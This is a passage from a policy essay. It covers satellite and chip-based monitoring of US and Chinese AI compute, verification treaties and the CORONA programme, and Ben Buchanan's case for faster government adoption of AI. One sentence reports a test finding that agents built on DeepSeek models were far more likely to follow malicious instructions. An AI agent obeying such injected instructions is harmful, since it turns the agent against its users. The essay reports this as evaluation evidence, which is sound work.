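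Epoch AI's later results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power. Estimates based on manufacturers' specifications could be off by a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It tuned its model partly on the sites it used to check it, so the estimates may be less accurate than that figure suggests. The errors can be much larger when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

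Heim and Pilz were right about the chips themselves. When Epoch AI has no direct information, it infers the type of chip from estimates of which company owned which chips at the time. This works tolerably for Google or Microsoft. It would work less well for a Chinese company that had bought its chips secretly, and the permits and company statements that help correct estimates in the United States may not be available in China.

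A picture also doesn't show who is using the compute. AI companies rent much of theirs, often under secret contracts, and Epoch AI marks even Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as "speculative". A Chinese company can rent chips in another country without importing any, and counting buildings in China would miss that compute. The American government has responded with a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

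Some sites also remain undiscovered. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. That is close to the coverage the American agencies claimed in September 1961. But Epoch AI can compare what it has found with an estimate of all the AI chips sold, while the agencies had no such total for missiles.

Analysts can also check chip records and satellite images against each other. The chips that Huawei obtained through TSMC, equivalent to a million H100s, would draw about 1.5 gigawatts at the Colossus rate, five times as much as Colossus. They would probably draw more, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Satellites could not have detected the order, but such a large power demand has to leave detectable signs somewhere. Wasil and colleagues consider ways a government could hide those signs, such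 as spreading the chips over many small sites, putting a data centre underground or pumping its heat into a lake. They suggest infrared cameras and monitoring the electricity grid as further checks. Each disguise also adds cost and delay.

### Compute and capability

Even a perfect count of chips would not show how good a country's models are. In his RAND commentary, Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A country with less of it can still produce one excellent model, because a company uses only part of its compute to train its best model. But the country cannot run as many experiments, support as many companies or serve as many users. On this view, compute is a better guide to how much AI a country can use than to how good its best model is.

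Chinese developers can also gain capability without building the compute for it. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, describes "adversarial distillation", in which they extract capabilities from American models through unauthorised access. Better algorithms have a similar effect, and neither is visible in satellite photographs of data centres.

Anyone who can obtain a model can test it, though, which nobody could do with an SS-6. *Red Lines*, a 2026 CNAS report, assesses systems from seven leading Chinese developers and reports, for example, that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Such tests are far better evidence about released models than any count of chips, but they leave the old uncertainty about unreleased ones. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, points out in The Cipher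 Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) that China operates models it has not made public, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

### Monitoring as spying

Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, but an agreement to limit AI would probably need more than satellites, because images can't show whether the chips in a building are training a forbidden model. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computation. To check that a run had stayed below the limit, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how fast the inspected country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

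Better technology does not remove this problem, since software that is good at finding a forbidden run is also good at extracting secrets from innocent-looking records. A country must also worry about what its rival could later infer from data handed over today. Daley describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads each side to hand over less, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Opponents of the treaty then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the spying worse.

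How much uncertainty a government should accept is a political judgement. Early in 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and Khrushchev offered three. Both numbers were such judgements, and Daley says neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests altogether. Daley takes his history from cases like this one and mentions satellites only in general terms.

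The danger of spying is a stronger objection to inspections and chip logs than to satellites, which the United States and China both fly anyway. The two countries could start as SALT I did, by limiting what each can already see. Something similar has happened on a small scale at Colossus. xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines there, aerial photographs showed 35 in the spring of 2025, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. By October a satellite image showed 12. Turbines are easy to count, but a limit on the size of data centres would control capability only loosely. Daley defends monitoring training compute in the near term but expects it to become a poorer guide to capability, partly because a model can gain abilities without a new training run by using more computation when it answers.

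### Would a true count calm a race?

Recent estimates put the United States ahead in AI models, but by different margins. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang, puts the American lead at six to nine months. Later that month, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) puts the lead at several months or more, while The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a lead that has shrunk from over a year to two or three months. Heim had expected Chinese models to catch up during 2025. Most of these later estimates suggest that they either did not catch up or did not stay level for long.

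The American lead in compute is much larger. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much as China. In 2025 Heim wrote that the ratio was roughly ten, although his chart gives the United States 77 percent of capacity and China 12 percent, which implies a ratio between six and seven. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even on very generous assumptions Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. Nvidia sells to many countries, so these figures do not compare the two countries' compute, but they give little reason to expect China to catch up soon by making its own chips.

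Compute monitoring could therefore test a claim that China had secretly caught up with the United States in compute. If the United States appears to have seven times as much compute as China, observers would have to be missing six-sevenths of China's compute for the claim to be true. Monitoring could not show whether Chinese models are three months behind or nine, which is what people mostly argue about.

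A small American lead also doesn't settle what to do. Vagle and Wang both start from an American lead, but Vagle thinks fear of China is a poor reason to refuse to slow down, while Wang wants the country to pull further ahead. Others think the size of the lead is the wrong thing to measure, so no count of data centres would reassure them. *Red Lines* urges Americans to judge Chinese systems by what they can do. A speaker on a podcast from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2026), said that even a steady gap of six to nine months becomes a concern once the models pass certain thresholds.

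In 1961 the satellite count showed that the supposed Soviet missile lead did not exist, and the United States went on building missiles. An accurate count of AI compute would instead confirm an American lead, which may be harder to give up. Daley thinks both countries might accept monitoring if both expected any lead to be temporary. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

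## Ben Buchanan's case for ambitious government adoption

Ben Buchanan thinks America's lead in compute will be wasted unless the government learns to use AI while the lead lasts. He worked in the Biden White House for all four years and, according to Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025), was special adviser for AI from June 2023 until January 2025. He was among the officials who pushed for the 2022 controls on selling advanced chips to China. He now teaches at Johns Hopkins University and has disclosed that he advises Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies, some of which would earn more if the government took his advice.

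Buchanan made his case in late 2025 in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast. He divides the competition with China into building the best models, winning the world market for them, and adoption in national security. Adoption here means putting AI into an agency's daily work, as distinct from inventing or buying it. Compute helps most with building models. Buchanan says that even the best defence of the chip controls is only that the lead "buys us time", and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points".

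### The tank and the admiral

Buchanan draws his warning from the history of the tank. As he tells it, the British and French invented it late in the First World War without really knowing what to do with it, and the Germans worked out how to use it and overran Europe. He is "deathly afraid" that American companies will invent advanced AI and another country will work out how to fight with it.

Buchanan's tank example simplifies the history. The British and French used hundreds of tanks in 1918, and together they had more than Germany in May 1940. This arguably strengthens his point, because the French spread many of their tanks among the infantry, while the Germans massed theirs in armoured divisions with radios and air support. Similarly, an agency could give everyone an AI model and still fall behind.

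Buchanan adds that AI is probably the first revolutionary technology since the railway to come almost entirely from private companies. This overlooks the telephone and the car, but the contrast with the Cold War is fair. Back then, companies did much of the work on nuclear weapons and spacecraft, but the government paid for it and decided what it wanted. With AI, the government has to find uses for something that companies built for other customers.

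Buchanan cites CORONA as an example of the ambition he wants the agencies to show in using AI. He calls it "just insane" that dropping film from orbit worked, and says such projects take political protection, a lot of ambition and sometimes a lot of money. He also asks who will be AI's Rickover, referring to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the US Navy's development of nuclear propulsion. The first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955, and Rickover ran the programme until 1982.

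Rickover is a good example of one person driving a new technology into military use, but an odd example of moving fast. He was notoriously strict about reactor safety and hard on contractors, and someone with the same temperament working on AI might reject many products. Buchanan, who has never worked in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, told Schneider that the current system probably constrains anyone who tries to act like Rickover.

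### Using AI and understanding it

Buchanan cites CORONA to argue for government adoption of AI. He wants to know how quickly agencies can put a new model to work after Google or Anthropic releases it, including on classified networks, and how far they will redesign their work around it. He compares that redesign to how factory owners had to rearrange their factories for engines and electricity.

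Later in the interview, Buchanan also argues that the government should be able to understand AI, including what rivals are doing with it, and he cites the early space age as a precedent. The United States, he says, built "entire agencies essentially out of whole cloth" to put intelligence equipment in space and work out what the Soviets were doing there. He thinks the intelligence agencies need a change of that size, though he isn't asking for a new agency.

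Schneider objected that space was a discrete technology. Somebody had to build the satellites, and then the photographs went to people who already knew about Soviet missiles. AI could change a great many jobs inside the agencies, and Schneider doubted that setting up a separate body would be enough. Buchanan agreed. He said his answer had been about how agencies confront the technology, not how they change the way they work, and that AI will alter organisations "in a way that space fundamentally did not". He said the Biden administration had barely begun to answer the question of how agencies change the way they work.

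This is a large concession. The space precedent remains a reasonably strong argument for training analysts and collecting intelligence on foreign AI, but it is a much weaker guide to reorganising an agency, for which Buchanan's factories are the better comparison.

Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, used the U-2 in much the same way while in office. In *Spy vs. AI*, published in Foreign Affairs, she calls the plane an "audacious moonshot" and urges the intelligence agencies to draw on private industry again. She credits it with "near-real-time" insights and with photographing Soviet missiles in Cuba. But the U-2's film had to be flown home and developed, and it took the Cuban pictures in 1962, six years after its first flights over the Soviet Union.

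An adviser to Palantir, a software company that the CIA's venture capital arm once backed, also cites CORONA in *How Does the Intelligence Community Adapt in the Age of AI?*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. He proposes that intelligence agencies begin by using AI to declassify old records. This is a modest but sensible first step, since CORONA's film stayed secret for 23 years after the last flight.

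### How CORONA was run

Eisenhower's backing made CORONA possible. He approved the idea in February 1958, and on 16 April Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, sent the White House a detailed plan. The CIA's *CORONA Program History Volume II Governmental Activities* (1976) records that Bissell had approval by telephone the same day. The plan called for 12 launches, a working system by about June 1959 and an end to the programme by spring 1960. The first pictures came 14 months late, but Eisenhower kept the programme going through its failures.

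Bissell managed the program with Air Force Brigadier General Osmund Ritland, his former deputy on the U-2. Over three days in March 1958, they met the contractors at the Flamingo Motel in San Mateo, California, and settled the launch site, the film capsule and an initial order of ten vehicles. The CIA took charge of the camera, secret purchasing and security. The Air Force oversaw construction of the rockets and spacecraft, launched them and recovered the film. ARPA, a new Pentagon research agency, loosely supervised the program.

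Private companies built CORONA. Lockheed was the prime contractor and made the Agena, Douglas made the Thor rocket, General Electric made the capsule and Kodak supplied the film. Fairchild built the first cameras, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, before the programme switched to Itek. Itek was only a few months old when it proposed its camera. This helps Buchanan's case, because it shows that the government could work fast with a start-up in 1958.

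Part of the money came from a reserve that Dulles controlled as CIA director, and the CIA could sign contracts without following the usual rules. The agency removed the sums from its history before releasing it in 2004, so the document does not give CORONA's cost.

Secrecy kept the programme out of public argument, but it also hindered the work. At first Bissell personally approved everyone who learned of the project, and his staff sometimes held meetings twice, once with only cleared people present. Optica, the optics society, reports that although CORONA was Eisenhower's highest priority, it was too secret to get priority for the polyester film it needed from Kodak. Work stalled until Bissell quietly intervened.

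The CIA did not begin with a large organisation either. Its CORONA staff all had other duties, and in April 1960 they concluded that the agency might leave the programme by the end of 1961. Two weeks later the Soviets shot down Powers's U-2, and after that nobody wanted to give up satellites.

CORONA had been returning pictures for more than a year when, on 6 September 1961, Cabell signed the agreement to create the National Reconnaissance Office for the CIA and Gilpatric signed for the Pentagon. The new office had a small staff drawn from both organizations and kept its existence secret. An agreement in May 1962 gave its director broad control over money and engineering.

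Buchanan is right that the government built a new agency for satellites, but it did so to settle who would control a programme that already worked. Photo interpretation was older than both the agency and the programme. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) cites an official history of the national interpretation centre that starts in 1952, before the U-2 flew. The interpreters who studied CORONA's film already had years of practice.

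The new office did not end the quarrels either. In 1963 its director asked the CIA to give up CORONA. The CIA refused, pointing out that the Air Force's Thor and Agena had caused most of the failures. They caused nine failures in that year's 16 launches of CORONA and its sister satellites. Officials also argued over a vaguely worded paragraph in Lockheed's contract that had caused no trouble under Bissell and Ritland. The early arrangement evidently relied on the two men's trust in each other, and an AI effort that relies on a leader like Rickover could have similar trouble when he leaves.

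The biggest difference from AI is that the government commissioned CORONA for a single task, photographing a closed country. It could check whether a mission had worked by developing the film. A frontier AI model is a general product with many other customers, and an agency must first decide what to use it for. When the model fails, it may give a plausible wrong answer that nobody notices.

### Adoption from 2024 to 2026

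Buchanan recalls that AI models were unavailable on government computers, even unclassified ones, for almost all of his time in the White House. In October 2024, three months before his administration left office, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Buchanan helped to write. The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge* reported that the memorandum was meant to push more agencies into using AI.

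In the January 2026 strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth answered Buchanan's question about speed by setting a goal of having the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. He also set up seven projects, each under a single leader who would report progress monthly, and a board that could waive any requirement not written into law. One project, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini.

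On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. He also told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, which is close to what Buchanan wanted when he made his comparison with the early space age.

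The administration presented this as a sharp break. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Biden's memorandum had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy itself (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). He seems right about adoption, since both presidents wanted more of it.

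The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures, continues the work that CORONA began. In *National Security Space Programs*, its deputy director, Markham (2026), told Congress in March that automated tools do about 30 percent of basic analytic work. Maven, a system that picks out objects in images, had more than 30,000 active users, and military commands reported that it had cut the time to find an object by as much as 80 percent in some cases.

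These figures show that people are using the tools, but not how well. The 80 percent is a best case, "basic" work leaves out the hard judgements, and Markham gave no error rates. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the NGA, describes analysts who still scan images and assess changes by hand. She says the technology is mature and blames the institutions. Classification keeps developers from seeing the images they need to retrain a model, and approval rules can block updates just when a model needs them.

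Pierson thinks Maven, which began in 2017, succeeded because its developers chose one valuable task and fitted it into analysts' existing work. That approach resembles CORONA much more than giving a chatbot to three million people does.

The NGA does have a pressing reason to automate. In *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, Bredenkamp (2026) expects the data the agency takes in to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. In May she promised a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026).

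The National Reconnaissance Office has the same problem with its satellites. In *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, its director, Scolese (2026), said the office had added more than 200 satellites in two years and would soon have more than human operators could manage. He said it was doubling its stock of graphics processors, the chips that run AI, within the fiscal year, and had cut the average time to develop a new capability from more than five years to about three. CORONA took two and a half years from approval to its first pictures, though it was a far simpler machine.

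### The case for going more slowly

An error in this work can kill someone. Pierson notes that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but someone choosing a target may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. Pierson also notes that a model trained on old pictures can go out of date as an enemy modifies its equipment. Scolese worries about systems that combine several kinds of data, because people can't always check their answers immediately. He wants to see inside the "black box" before his agency relies on it.

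The government also depends on its suppliers in a way it never did with CORONA. Markham said the NGA "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build for itself, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency whose firing Buchanan laments, says the United States cannot replicate the technology or easily abandon it.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an example of the problems that dependence can cause. By Nguyen's account, the company refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, so it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other companies. In his June memorandum, Trump required that no supplier be able to disable a system that troops rely on. That rule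 protects a mission already under way, but it can't make a company sell the government its next model. Horowitz asks how the country gains by losing the technology of a leading AI company. Buchanan advises Anthropic, so he has an interest in the answer, although he gave the interview before the June memorandum.

Oversight may be the hardest part of CORONA to defend as a model, since a small group ran the program in secret and the government lied to the public about it. A camera over the Soviet Union did little to threaten Americans' privacy, but AI that can search their records might threaten it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* criticises Trump for telling agencies to respect civil liberties with little guidance on how to do so. Nguyen thinks Congress should write limits on surveillance into law rather than let the executive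 decide what is lawful.

Buchanan told Schneider that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies can reasonably go "a little bit slower" than a five-person start-up, because lives depend on their work. Hegseth's strategy leaves less room for delay. He wrote that staff must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a system does something other than what its users intend. He offered no evidence for that weighting, and it can hardly be right for every use, since frequent errors would do far more harm in a model that picks targets than in one that summarises contracts.

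But waiting is also dangerous. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* describes how a government that had put off using AI might rush it into service after a crisis, and suggests preparing teams of experts who could be lent to agencies at short notice. Trump's June memorandum orders officials to start building a similar reserve of AI specialists from outside government.
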